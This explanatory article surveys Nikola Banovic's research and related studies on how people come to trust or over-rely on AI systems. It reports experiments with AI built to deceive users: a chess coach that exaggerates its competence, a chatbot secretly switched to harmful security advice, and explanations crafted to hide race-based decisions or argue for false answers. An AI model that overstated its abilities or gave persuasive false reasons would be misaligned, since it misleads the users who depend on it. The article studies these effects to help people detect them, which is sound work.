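# Nikola Banovic on trustworthy AI: why users' trust should match what a system deserves

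## Trust, trustworthiness and Banovic's argument

Nikola Banovic is an associate professor of computer science and engineering at the University of Michigan. He works in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers that suit them. Within that field he works on explainable AI (XAI), methods that show people why a system gave an output or how well it works. These methods are usually meant for engineers, but Banovic designs and tests explanations for end-users, people who use an AI system they did not build and who usually have no technical training. On his website, he describes the purpose as helping them "decide when and how to use such computational technology". He received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2018 and joined Michigan the same year. In 2023 he won a CAREER award, the US National Science Foundation's grant for early-career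 faculty, for work on explainable AI. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists the award at $582,031 over five years.

Also in 2023, he and three co-authors argued that building trustworthy AI is not enough to protect users. A bad system can present itself as open and capable, and users may then trust it over a good one. The argument depends on several words that people use almost interchangeably in everyday speech.

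### The terms

Trust, as used here, is a person's willingness to depend on a system. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that make a system deserve that willingness, such as competence, transparency and fairness. The two may not match. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a paper on AI ethics principles, describes trustworthiness as a property and trust as an attitude that users must grant, and says the match between them "is not automatic". Some researchers define trust differently. *Between map and maze*, a review of 82 papers on AI in healthcare, counted 19 that treat trust as an attitude and 12 that treat it as a belief or confidence in the system. Some of the reviewed papers state explicitly that people can trust untrustworthy systems.

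Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, use the philosopher Goldberg's definition of reliance, which says that to rely on a thing to do something is to act on the supposition that it will. People rely on seat belts and heating systems in this sense. A nurse whose hospital requires her to follow a program's ranking of patients relies on the program even if she thinks poorly of it. A colleague who thinks highly of the program but never uses it does not rely on it. Some studies measure trust by questionnaire and others by counting how often people take a system's advice, and the two measures need not agree.

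Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's actual trustworthiness, so matching it by chance at one moment is not enough. Someone might trust a sound medical program because its screens look professional. Her trust fits the program for now, but it would stay just as high if an update ruined the program. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) classes such trust as unwarranted because the system's trustworthiness does not cause it, and warns that a user's correct expectations do not prove that her trust was warranted. It also concedes that unwarranted trust may suit some parties. A vendor is the obvious example, since it benefits from a sale whatever persuaded the buyer.

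The corresponding standard for behaviour is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

### A worked example

Suppose an adviser, human or machine, answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person working alone answers 60 correctly. Their errors are independent, so the adviser is no more likely to fail on the questions the person finds hard. Multiplying the rates gives the sizes of four groups of cases.

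| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser right | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Adviser wrong | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

A person who always follows the adviser gets 70 answers right, but her over-reliance loses her 18 that she would have got right alone. A person who never follows the adviser gets 60 right, and her under-reliance loses her 28 that the adviser got right. Someone who followed the adviser in exactly the right cases would get 42 + 28 + 18 = 88 right. In the remaining 12 cases, neither the person nor the adviser has the right answer.

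A person can't reach 88 just by knowing that the adviser is right 70% of the time. The two disagree on 46 questions, and the adviser is right on 28 of those, or about 61%. If she knows nothing more about each question, her best policy is to side with the adviser every time, which gives her a score of 70. It would be unfair to call her gullible for losing the 18 questions she would have got right alone. To do better, she needs information about the particular case, such as a sign that the adviser is unsure, a reason she can check, or a fact she knows and the adviser lacks. Much of researchers' hope for explanations is that they will provide this information.

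Choosing the better of two systems is a different task from catching a system's individual mistakes. If a second adviser is right only 50 times in 100, a person who blindly follows it gets 50 right, fewer than she would alone. To avoid this, she needs to make only one judgement about overall competence, even if she can't catch individual mistakes. She could also do well without choosing the better adviser. With perfect case-by-case reliance, even the poor one would bring her to 80, ten more than she gets by blindly following the good one. An experiment that shows people failing at one of these tasks therefore doesn't show how they would do at the other.

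More trust is a poor goal in itself. A person who switches from never following advice to always following it gets ten more answers right with the good adviser but ten fewer with the bad one.

### The argument of 2023

Banovic, Zhuoran Yang and colleagues (2023) make their case in *Being Trustworthy is Not Enough*. In outline it runs:

1. Trustworthy AI is, among other things, competent, transparent and fair.
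2. End-users may fail to recognise that an AI system is incompetent.
3. An untrustworthy system can therefore exaggerate its competence under the guise of transparency.
4. The exaggeration gives it an unfair advantage over trustworthy systems.
5. Designers should therefore build interactions that help end-users assess trustworthiness.

Banovic's opening definition is modest compared with the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. The guidelines have seven requirements, and Zanotti and colleagues list privacy, human oversight and accountability among them. By Banovic's definition, a system that overstates its competence also fails on transparency, even if its display seems to disclose something. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) describe this difference by separating a model's trustworthiness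 from the "trustworthiness cues" that an interface presents to users. They stress that developers and designers choose those cues.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that users may not recognise incompetence. This is plausible partly because people ask for advice on subjects they know little about, and they would need the knowledge they lack to judge the answers. In the worked example, the person disagrees with the good adviser on 46 questions in 100 and with the bad one on 50. Unless somebody tells her the correct answers, she has little else to help her tell the advisers apart, and she could easily attribute such a small difference to chance. Feedback would help her, but in many settings it comes late or never. For example, a lender that rejects an applicant doesn't find out whether he would have repaid the loan.

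A user who cannot judge a system by its results will judge it by what it displays about itself, and a claim of 90% accuracy looks the same whether or not it is true. Suppose the good adviser honestly reports 70% accuracy, while the bad one reports 90% but is right only 50% of the time. A user who believes both will pick the bad one and get 50 correct answers out of 100 instead of 70. The honest developer loses a customer and now has a reason to exaggerate too. This helps explain the paper's title, since competence and honesty do not win users for a system if users cannot tell them from imitations.

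The last step of the argument, from the problem to the remedy, is weaker than the others. The conclusion that users need help follows only if nobody else keeps bad systems away from them. A regulator could address the same problem by testing systems and punishing false accuracy claims, and Liao and Sundar recommend separating trustworthiness from its communication as groundwork for regulating how AI systems are designed. Helping users and policing sellers are compatible, but the premises give no basis for dividing effort between them.

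Banovic and colleagues tested the claims about users in the same paper. They had two chess engines coach human players and counted how often the players took each engine's advice.

### From adoption to detection

Banovic's earlier public emphasis was on the adoption of AI. The abstract for his December 2020 seminar at Michigan, *Explainability and Interpretability through Interaction*, describes AI systems as struggling to explain their decisions, "which is necessary for adoption of such models in practice". In that framing, the problem is people's reluctance to use AI, and explanation is the solution. Many researchers shared this view. Everett and colleagues, in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe computer scientists trying to ensure adoption by building AI in ways they hope will earn trust.

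Banovic gave a talk titled *Detecting and Countering Untrustworthy Artificial Intelligence* five times in 2023. His CV lists it at Glasgow in May, as a keynote at an International Conference on Machine Learning workshop in July, at Virginia and Michigan in November, and at Toronto in December. The title implies that people should spot and resist some AI systems, which a programme aimed purely at adoption would not encourage.

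A title is weak evidence of what a speaker said, though, and the change seems to be one of emphasis. The 2020 abstract already included a plan to explain the "capabilities and limitations" of models, and someone who learns a system's limitations may decide not to use it. The older goal also still appears in a 2025 paper on self-driving cars by Somayeh Molaei, Lionel Robert and Banovic, which opens with the idea that better understanding can improve "utilization and acceptance". The two goals are compatible as long as explanations increase the use of good systems and reduce the use of bad ones, but they conflict when an explanation makes people more willing to use a system regardless of its quality.

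### Should anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to call AI either trustworthy or untrustworthy. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group behind the European guidelines, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because he thinks only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. As Zanotti and colleagues reconstruct the argument, a trustworthy party must have the right motives, or goodwill, or must honour moral obligations towards the person who trusts it. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or obligations, so they cannot be trustworthy. They cannot be untrustworthy either, on this view, because the concept does not apply to them. The argument would therefore rule out both Banovic's phrase "untrustworthy AI" and the guidelines' "trustworthy AI".

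Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, concludes that the field should speak of "reliable AI" and worry about whether the organisations and individuals using AI are trustworthy. Banovic's argument still largely holds in these terms. A chess program that overstates its strength misleads the user even though it has no intention to cheat, and somebody wrote the overstatement or let it stand.

There are also reasons to keep the word "trustworthy". *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* objects that Ryan's side applies expectations from human relationships to machines without justifying this. Zanotti and colleagues think "reliable" is too narrow a term. They give the example of a program that detects skin cancer very well in testing but does worse on dark skin, because the data contained too few patients with dark skin. A good overall test score can hide that unfairness, and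 they want "trustworthy" to cover fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy as well as accuracy. They propose a separate concept of trust for AI that shares a core with trust between people. Both kinds of trust involve reliability and something beyond it, and in both the person who trusts is vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome.

A more practical objection is that people who trust a system stop monitoring it. Zanotti and colleagues discuss an account of medical AI in which a physician at first relies on a system while watching how it performs and revising her opinion of it. She trusts the system once she stops revising her opinion and simply relies on it. The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo told The Next Web (2020) that trust means delegating a task and no longer supervising it. She considered this the wrong attitude to a technology that attackers can manipulate without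 the user noticing.

Giacomo Zanotti, lead author of the 2023 defence of trustworthy AI, has since developed this worry in *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted* (2025). He still wants systems to be trustworthy, but he denies that developers should aim for people's actual trust. According to the abstract, which the business consultancy OwnYourAI reproduces on its website, he argues that trust responds to contextual and non-rational factors that may have little to do with what a system deserves. He also argues that some popular ways of fostering trust are ethically questionable, and that trust may lead people to rely, without monitoring, on systems whose risks are largely unknown.

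Trust need not exclude monitoring, since someone can be willing to depend on an adviser and still check its work. If trust did exclude monitoring by definition, "calibrated trust" would be close to a contradiction, because people can't adjust their trust to a system's quality after they stop looking at it. Anyone who prefers that definition can call depending on a system while checking it "reliance" instead. The choice of word doesn't affect the arithmetic of 70, 60 and 88, or Banovic's evidence, because he and his colleagues measured trust by how often people followed advice.

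Zanotti's concern still stands as a claim about behaviour: once people come to trust a system, they may check it less. Someone who verifies all 100 answers saves no work by having an adviser, so in practice she will check only some, ideally looking hardest where a mistake would do the most harm. Zanotti and Banovic largely agree that trust is fickle. Zanotti concludes that developers should work on the system and leave trust alone, whereas Banovic also wants to improve the user's judgement. Someone choosing between two systems, one of which overstates its abilities, gets little help from being told that both should have been trustworthy.

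## The chess experiment: can an incompetent AI win users' trust?

Banovic and three co-authors used chess to test whether a bad AI system can draw users away from a good one. They had 120 participants play three games against a chess engine while two other engines coached them by suggesting moves. One coach was competent and fair, and the other was incompetent and unfair. The researchers varied how open the coaches were about their competence, but the incompetent coach always exaggerated. They measured trust by how often participants relied on the coaches' suggestions.

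Participants wrongly trusted the bad coach, and the researchers concluded that an untrustworthy AI can deceive its users. The abstract of *Being Trustworthy is Not Enough* gives no reliance rates or test statistics for this result, so the finding could be mild or severe. It also doesn't define "unfair" or describe how well the participants played. Participants may have followed both coaches equally often, which would mean they failed to notice a difference, or they may have followed the bad one more often, which would mean something about it attracted them, probably the exaggeration.

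Even then, the design would make it hard to attribute participants' reliance to the exaggeration alone. The bad coach was incompetent and unfair as well as misleading, and the experiment included no weak coach that disclosed its weakness. Without that comparison, we can't separate the effect of the false claims from people's readiness to take any coach's advice.

### Why a bad coach can pass for a good one

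A chess move is good or bad because of what it leads to, often many moves later. A strong player can work out some of those consequences, but a novice has little basis for judging a suggested move unless it immediately gives away a piece.

The result of the game provides feedback, but it comes late and depends on much besides the coach. Suppose, for illustration, that a player wins 60% of games with a good coach and 40% with a bad one, with no draws. Over three games, she still has about a 35% chance of winning at least two with the bad coach, and the same chance of losing at least two with the good one. If she takes some suggestions and ignores others, she must also work out whether a loss was the coach's fault or her own.

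People seem to be bad at working out which decision caused a loss. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) analysed how 26 people played a naval battle game with two AI advisers. One adviser recommended how many aircraft to use in defence, and the other how many to send on the attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and could see a running score. They changed their play more after bad games than after good ones, but they often misjudged which decisions had caused the failure and which adviser was responsible. The sample is small, but a chess game involves dozens of decisions, so finding the one that lost it should be no easier.

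When the games themselves teach a player so little, a coach's stated strength carries more weight, and overstating it costs the developer almost nothing.

If poor feedback protects a bad adviser, people should do much better when somebody promptly tells them the right answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with chatbots. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer each time. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the chatbot was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all of them. The fifth was a question the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the chatbot argued for the wrong answer.

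The researchers randomly chose which students would learn the correct answer after each question. They also gave some students a one-line hint, labelled as coming from an AI assistant, in place of a conversation. These are the percentages of students who gave up their correct answer on the fifth question:

| The AI's first four answers | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
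|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, four questions were enough to make students much warier of the bad chatbot. Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no significant difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The hints are more like a chess coach's bare suggestions than the conversations are. They persuaded fewer people, but the pattern was similar.

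Feedback also had a drawback. The students who most often gave up correct answers had rightly learned that their chatbot was reliable, but they missed its one mistake.

Users may trust a bad system from the start. In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human advisers. When participants disagreed with their adviser on the first question, before it had any track record, GPT-5 persuaded them 83% of the time and humans 50%. The researchers conclude that trust in chatbots tends to start high and fall when people see evidence of errors. A bad chatbot can therefore keep users' trust if they never see that evidence.

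### Does following advice amount to trust?

A participant can follow a suggestion without trusting the coach. She may be curious, have nothing to lose, or think the experimenters want her to follow it. She may also have already chosen the same move, in which case the count of followed suggestions includes a decision she made without the coach.

Comparing two coaches partly solves this problem. A wish to please the experimenters should raise reliance on both coaches about equally, so it can't explain why someone would follow the bad one more. But it could explain why someone followed both equally, and a researcher might then mistake obedience for an inability to tell the coaches apart.

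Some researchers instead measure trust by how much people will risk. In the experiments in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), people bet according to how much they trusted an AI system. They bet less after it gave confidently wrong answers, and their bets stayed lower after those answers stopped. *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of research on trust in autonomous systems, describes a game that measured trust by how many coins a player would risk with an opponent. Players risked more with an opponent they knew to be an AI than with one they believed to be human, although both were computer programs.

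If people have money at stake, idle curiosity can't explain why they rely on a system. But the coin game suggests that their trust can still depend on how the system comes across, so a better measure of trust wouldn't necessarily show people making better judgements.

Novices may also have had good reason to follow the bad coach. Even a weak chess engine can beat many beginners, so relying heavily on it could be sensible for a player with no other guidance. But the experiment also included a better coach, and even a very weak player wins fewer games by relying on the worse one.

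### Beyond chess

Losing a practice game has few consequences, so the participants had little reason to scrutinise their coaches. They might have been more careful if a mistake could have hurt someone.

Evidence from medicine suggests that bad AI advice can mislead even experts working on serious problems in their own field. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour, Banovic and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their X-rays and laboratory results. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 73.0%. When they saw predictions without explanations, their accuracy was 2.9 percentage points higher than this with a standard model and 11.3 points lower with a systematically biased one. The study only partly answers the objection, because no real patient was at risk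 and the researchers tested biased predictions rather than false claims of competence.

The chess engines also differ from today's chatbots, which give reasons in fluent prose and can defend an answer when a user challenges it. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, the conversations persuaded 42% of students to give up a correct answer, while the one-line hints persuaded 17%. The chess experiment may therefore understate the problem, although in principle a chatbot's reasons could also help users, since a weak argument may expose a wrong answer.

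In the chess study, the students who got feedback recognised the bad system within four questions. The study therefore supports only a narrow claim, that people can fail to recognise incompetence when they can't check the advice and learn little from how it turns out. Many ordinary uses of AI meet these conditions. Jones and colleagues give the example of a job application, which can fail for many reasons, so the result is weak evidence about the advice behind it.

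### A chatbot that turned bad

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, tested whether people would notice when a workplace chatbot began to give harmful security advice. The 15 participants, none of them cybersecurity professionals, imagined that a new employer had sent them a laptop and a chatbot to help set it up. Each participant completed five tasks on a working copy of Windows: choosing a password, configuring the firewall, installing antivirus software, deciding whether to encrypt the drive and setting the screen lock.

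For the first three tasks, participants used a chatbot that the researchers had trained to give sound advice, although it made some mistakes. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to one they had trained to give bad advice, such as using passwords of three or four characters or turning off the screen lock. They varied the order of the tasks so that each task came up with both chatbots. After every task, participants rated the trustworthiness of the instructions from one to five. The researchers checked these ratings against the conversations and, where necessary, against computer logs of what the participants had done.

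Eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. Each person received bad advice on two tasks, which implies that participants followed it on 20 of 30 tasks, but Lit and colleagues also report that participants completed only 16 using the bad advice. The lower figure may leave out people who followed the advice but didn't think they had finished the task. By either count, participants followed the bad advice more than half the time, and none reported suspecting the deception.

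The researchers still classed participants as trusting the good chatbot more often than the bad one, in 34 of 42 cases compared with 11 of 28. But some people followed advice they doubted. One participant with no experience of firewalls carried out the bad chatbot's instructions while reporting "little confidence in their correctness". A researcher who counted only actions would conclude that she trusted the chatbot. Actions still need to be recorded, because ratings alone would not reveal the security hole in her laptop.

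The two measures are not fully independent. When a participant gave the middle rating of three, the researchers looked at other evidence, including the participant's actions, to decide whether to count it as trust. Participants also always saw the bad chatbot last, so fatigue or impatience could have lowered its ratings.

The set-up probably made people more compliant than they would be at home. They had no internet access to check what they read, they knew researchers were observing them, and the written instructions told them to act on the chatbot's advice. Lit and colleagues argue that a new employee with a company chatbot might feel similar pressure. But that employee could search the web or ask a colleague. The study shows that people will often act on bad advice when a chatbot is their only adviser. It can't show that a bad chatbot would take users from a good one, the situation the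 chess experiment was meant to represent, because participants had no rival chatbot to choose.

Participants were best at spotting bad advice on subjects they understood. Only one of six trusted the bad advice about screen locks, since most people can see the danger of leaving a work computer unlocked. Four of six trusted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, which is bad practice but sounds like extra protection. This fits the explanation of the chess result, that novices struggle because they can't judge the advice themselves.

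Participants who couldn't judge the chatbot's advice often judged something easier to check, such as its directions for finding settings in Windows. The bad chatbot's directions were accurate, and people could confirm at once that a button was where it had said. One man refused to disable his screen lock but still raised his trust rating from two to three. Based on his conversation with the chatbot, the researchers attributed the increase to its accurate directions to the right settings panel. Another participant lost all trust in the chatbot after she tried to follow its directions in the wrong program.

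Recognising one piece of bad advice didn't always make people wary of the next. Two participants rated the chatbot one and two out of five after its screen-lock advice, but both raised their rating to three on the password task. One of them made a password from the names of a person and a pet. Jones and colleagues found something similar in their third experiment, among students who received no feedback. When a student disagreed with the chatbot during the first four conversations, the student came to agree with it 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong, so the students could sometimes detect false answers. Yet by the fifth question, they were no less likely to follow a chatbot that had been wrong every time.

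## How explanations mislead people

People who can't judge advice by its results might still judge it by the reasons behind it, and researchers hope explainable AI will make this possible. But explanations can mislead people in at least three ways. An explanation can hide what the system used to reach its answer, give a persuasive reason for a false answer, or accurately describe the system's reasoning and still fail to expose an error.

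An explanation that hides the basis of a decision or argues for a false answer can be deceptive, but only if somebody made or chose it to give people a false belief. An honest explanation that fails isn't deceptive. A chatbot that produces a bad reason for a wrong answer may mislead people without anyone intending it.

Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, distinguish lies about a decision from lies about its basis. A bank employee who dislikes an applicant might refuse him a loan, claim that the AI system recommended the refusal, and make up an explanation for it. An insurer might report its system's decision truthfully but conceal that the system used the applicant's health records. The exaggerating chess coach instead misled players about its overall competence.

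### Hiding what the system used

Some AI models are too complicated for anyone to read, so engineers explain them with a short list of if-then rules that imitates their behaviour. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, asked whether such a list could lead people to trust a model that doesn't deserve it. They call an explanation misleading if it leads a person to trust an untrustworthy model or distrust a trustworthy one, whether or not anyone intended that result.

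Engineers often grade these explanations by fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules and the model give the same output. An explanation with high fidelity can still mislead, because a permitted piece of information can stand in for a forbidden one. Suppose a lender's model refuses every applicant of one race and accepts everyone else. Two postcodes have 500 applicants each. In the first, 475 applicants belong to the refused group, and in the second, 25 do. The rule "refuse applicants from the first postcode" matches the model's decision for 950 of the 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity is 95%, even though it doesn't mention race. If each postcode contained only one of the two groups, the rule's fidelity would be 100%. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead in this way.

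The researchers tested the idea on bail decisions with 47 law students. The students first said which facts about a defendant a model should and shouldn't use. They most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted. 41 of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, each with a fidelity of 97% to 99%, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

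| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail record and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| An explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| An explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

The percentages are rough because each row has only about ten students, but the gap between 10% and 70% is too wide to dismiss. Leaving out race and gender accounted for most of that gap. The researchers had warned students that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes, but most of those who saw the cleaned-up versions still trusted the model.

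An outsider can sometimes expose a hidden factor by comparing cases. As Schneider and colleagues show, if two people differ in only one respect and get different decisions, that difference must have influenced the model. In the lending example, the model accepts 25 applicants from the first postcode, none of them in the refused group, although the rule would turn them down. A single applicant can't make this comparison because he sees only his own refusal.

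The remaining six law students could explore different explanations of the model, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that part of the problem was that somebody else chose which explanation the other students saw.

### Arguing for a false answer

A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any answer, even if that reason had nothing to do with how it reached the answer. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) measured how much such reasons change people's beliefs. They collected 11,780 observations from 589 participants, who rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI verdict on the headline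 and could revise their rating. Some saw only the word "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason that the researchers had generated with GPT-3, an early language model.

A wrong verdict on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. The verdict alone therefore accounted for about 70% of the total shift in each case.

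Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, and the difference may arise simply because people who already lean towards the right answer can't change their ratings as much when an honest explanation confirms it.

Some of the deceptive reasons were logically invalid, meaning that they wouldn't support the verdict even if they were true. For example, if an AI system rejects a report that a senator voted for a bill in 2020, "she left the senate in 2015" would justify the verdict if it were true, but "she comes from a small state" would not. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the reasons were invalid than when they were valid. For true headlines, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Danry and colleagues suggest teaching people to spot bad logic, which readers can do without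 knowing the facts. But this wouldn't protect them from a valid argument with a false premise, such as a false claim that the senator left in 2015.

Participants who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were about as susceptible to deceptive explanations as everyone else. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe false headlines when they saw deceptive explanations. But they rated their knowledge after seeing the AI feedback, so a persuasive explanation may have made them feel well informed.

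In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied what they call adversarial explanations, which an attacker shapes to keep people trusting a wrong answer. Each of their 205 participants saw 40 exam-style questions with an AI system's answers and explanations. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from one to seven and said what they had based the rating on. About 65% of the time, they named the explanation. In those cases, wrong answers received an average rating of 4.53 and right ones 4.59, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

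The near-tie is less worrying than it sounds, because participants who spotted an error would probably say they had relied on their own knowledge. Those who named the explanation would then disproportionately be people who had noticed nothing wrong. When participants cited their own knowledge, their trust ratings averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across the whole study, participants rated right answers about 0.4 points higher than wrong ones. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it didn't measure how much trust the explanations added.

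Fan and colleagues found that people with less formal education and the youngest adults were among the most vulnerable. Participants with at most some college education rated wrong answers only 0.19 points below right ones, compared with 0.56 points for those with a bachelor's degree. The gap was 0.14 points for people aged 18 to 24 and 1.07 for those aged 65 and over, although few participants were that old.

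The researchers also count people with strong initial trust in AI as especially vulnerable, but that depends on the definition of vulnerable. These participants rated wrong answers 4.61 on average, higher than less trusting participants did, but they also marked wrong answers down the most, by 1.17 points. Their trust was too high overall, yet it tracked the quality of the answers better than the sceptics' trust did.

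Even an explanation with almost no content can change people's minds. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to choose driving routes on maps marked with journey times. The researchers then showed participants AI recommendations, typically for longer routes, with explanations that offered no real justification. One style of explanation was entirely truthful but consisted of long-winded generalities about route planning. Forty-four participants switched routes at least once. The long-winded style was one of the two most effective, which both succeeded more than 43% of the time. It was also the most popular when participants were asked which AI system, if any, they would install in their own car, with 40% choosing it.

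When Masters and colleagues presented a bad recommendation without an explicit explanation, people switched only 10.7% of the time. Part of that drop probably came from the new format, a table that ranked the routes by speed and so made it obvious that switching meant taking a slower route.

### Honest explanations that miss the error

In the hospital trial that Banovic co-authored, explanations didn't protect people from bad advice, even though nobody had disguised the model's reasoning. Jabbour, Banovic and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 226 of their 457 clinicians to see explanations along with the AI predictions. The explanations were heatmaps, coloured overlays on a chest X-ray marking the areas that most influenced the prediction.

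Clinicians' unaided accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them.

One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an X-ray on which that model's heatmap highlighted areas outside the lungs, where bone density indicates a patient's age. Pneumonia is a lung disease, so clinicians could in principle have seen from the heatmap that something was wrong. Some still wrongly diagnosed the patient with pneumonia.

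A heatmap shows which areas of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not how they influenced it. To benefit from the heatmap when the model is wrong, a clinician must notice that the highlighted area is irrelevant, attribute this to a fault in the model rather than the display, and discard the prediction. Sarah Jabbour, the trial's first author, told the university that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating".

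With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate, after rounding, than those who didn't, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points. The heatmaps may therefore have reduced accuracy further, or they may have recovered nearly two thirds of the lost accuracy, a useful benefit that would still leave clinicians about four points below their accuracy without AI. The apparent gain from heatmaps with the standard model is also uncertain, since the intervals around 2.9 and 4.4 overlap widely.

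By Lakkaraju and Bastani's definition, a heatmap misled any clinician who saw it and still trusted the biased model. But a rule against dishonest explanations would have changed nothing in this trial, because the heatmaps accurately showed which parts of the image the model used.

### When people can check

Some of the best evidence for explanations comes from *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a paper that began as a warning against them. The study used two kinds of problem, picking the missing panel in a three-by-three visual pattern and answering logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each participant answered ten questions with help from an AI system that got six right and four wrong. Some saw the system's answer with a written explanation from a language model, and others saw it with the probability the system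 gave each option. In the table, recovery means rejecting a wrong AI answer and choosing the right one.

| Problem | Support | Followed right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzle | Explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzle | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

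The first version of the paper concluded from the puzzles that fluent explanations substantially suppress people's ability to recover from a model's errors. It reported a highly significant difference in recovery, but with the same test statistic it gave for accuracy, so the figure may have been a mistake. In August 2026, Cohen and colleagues posted a revision that reports no significant difference in recovery across the four kinds of AI support (p = .055). SmarterArticles' blog post *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) points out that the revision also has a new title and no longer uses the word "persuasion".

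A p-value of .055 just misses the usual cut-off of .05, and each group had only 20 people. With four wrong answers per person, the rates of 16.2% and 37.5% represent 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80. The difference may well be real, but a larger experiment would have to confirm it.

Explanations clearly helped on the LSAT questions. People who saw them got 72.5% right, compared with 60% for the AI system alone and 48.5% for people who saw only the system's answer. Recovery was also highest with explanations, but this result is less certain than the one for accuracy because the paper again gives identical test statistics for both.

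The contrast makes sense if explanations help people who can check them. A reader who learns that an LSAT argument confuses correlation with causation can check the passage to see whether it does. A reader with a verbal account of a visual pattern has to translate it back into shapes, which may take as much work as solving the puzzle. Cohen and colleagues caution that the two experiments also used different models and explanations, so the type of problem may not fully explain the contrast. The LSAT probabilities were also unreliable, since the model often assigned high probabilities to wrong answers. That could explain why probabilities did badly, but not why explanations did so much better than the bare answer.

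Vasconcelos and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023, after five studies in which 731 people worked through mazes with a simulated AI system. According to SmarterArticles' summary, people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against what they could gain. The difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how much people over-relied on the system. Earlier explanations may have failed to help because they didn't make checking easier.

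Fan and colleagues' results broadly fit this account. On easy questions, where participants could more often judge the answer themselves, they rated wrong answers 3.69 on average and right ones 4.98. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They also rated wrong answers lower in mathematics and logic, where a reader can follow the steps, but not in medicine and health, where checking a claim usually takes outside knowledge.

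People may focus on the wrong parts of an explanation even when it contains useful clues. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering quiz questions together, compared the explanations people chose with the explanations for correct answers. Whether an explanation showed an understanding of the question predicted a correct answer with 76% accuracy, and the coherence of its reasoning did so with 72% accuracy. People's choices followed more superficial features. For example, whether an explanation contained quotations predicted their choices with 70% accuracy.

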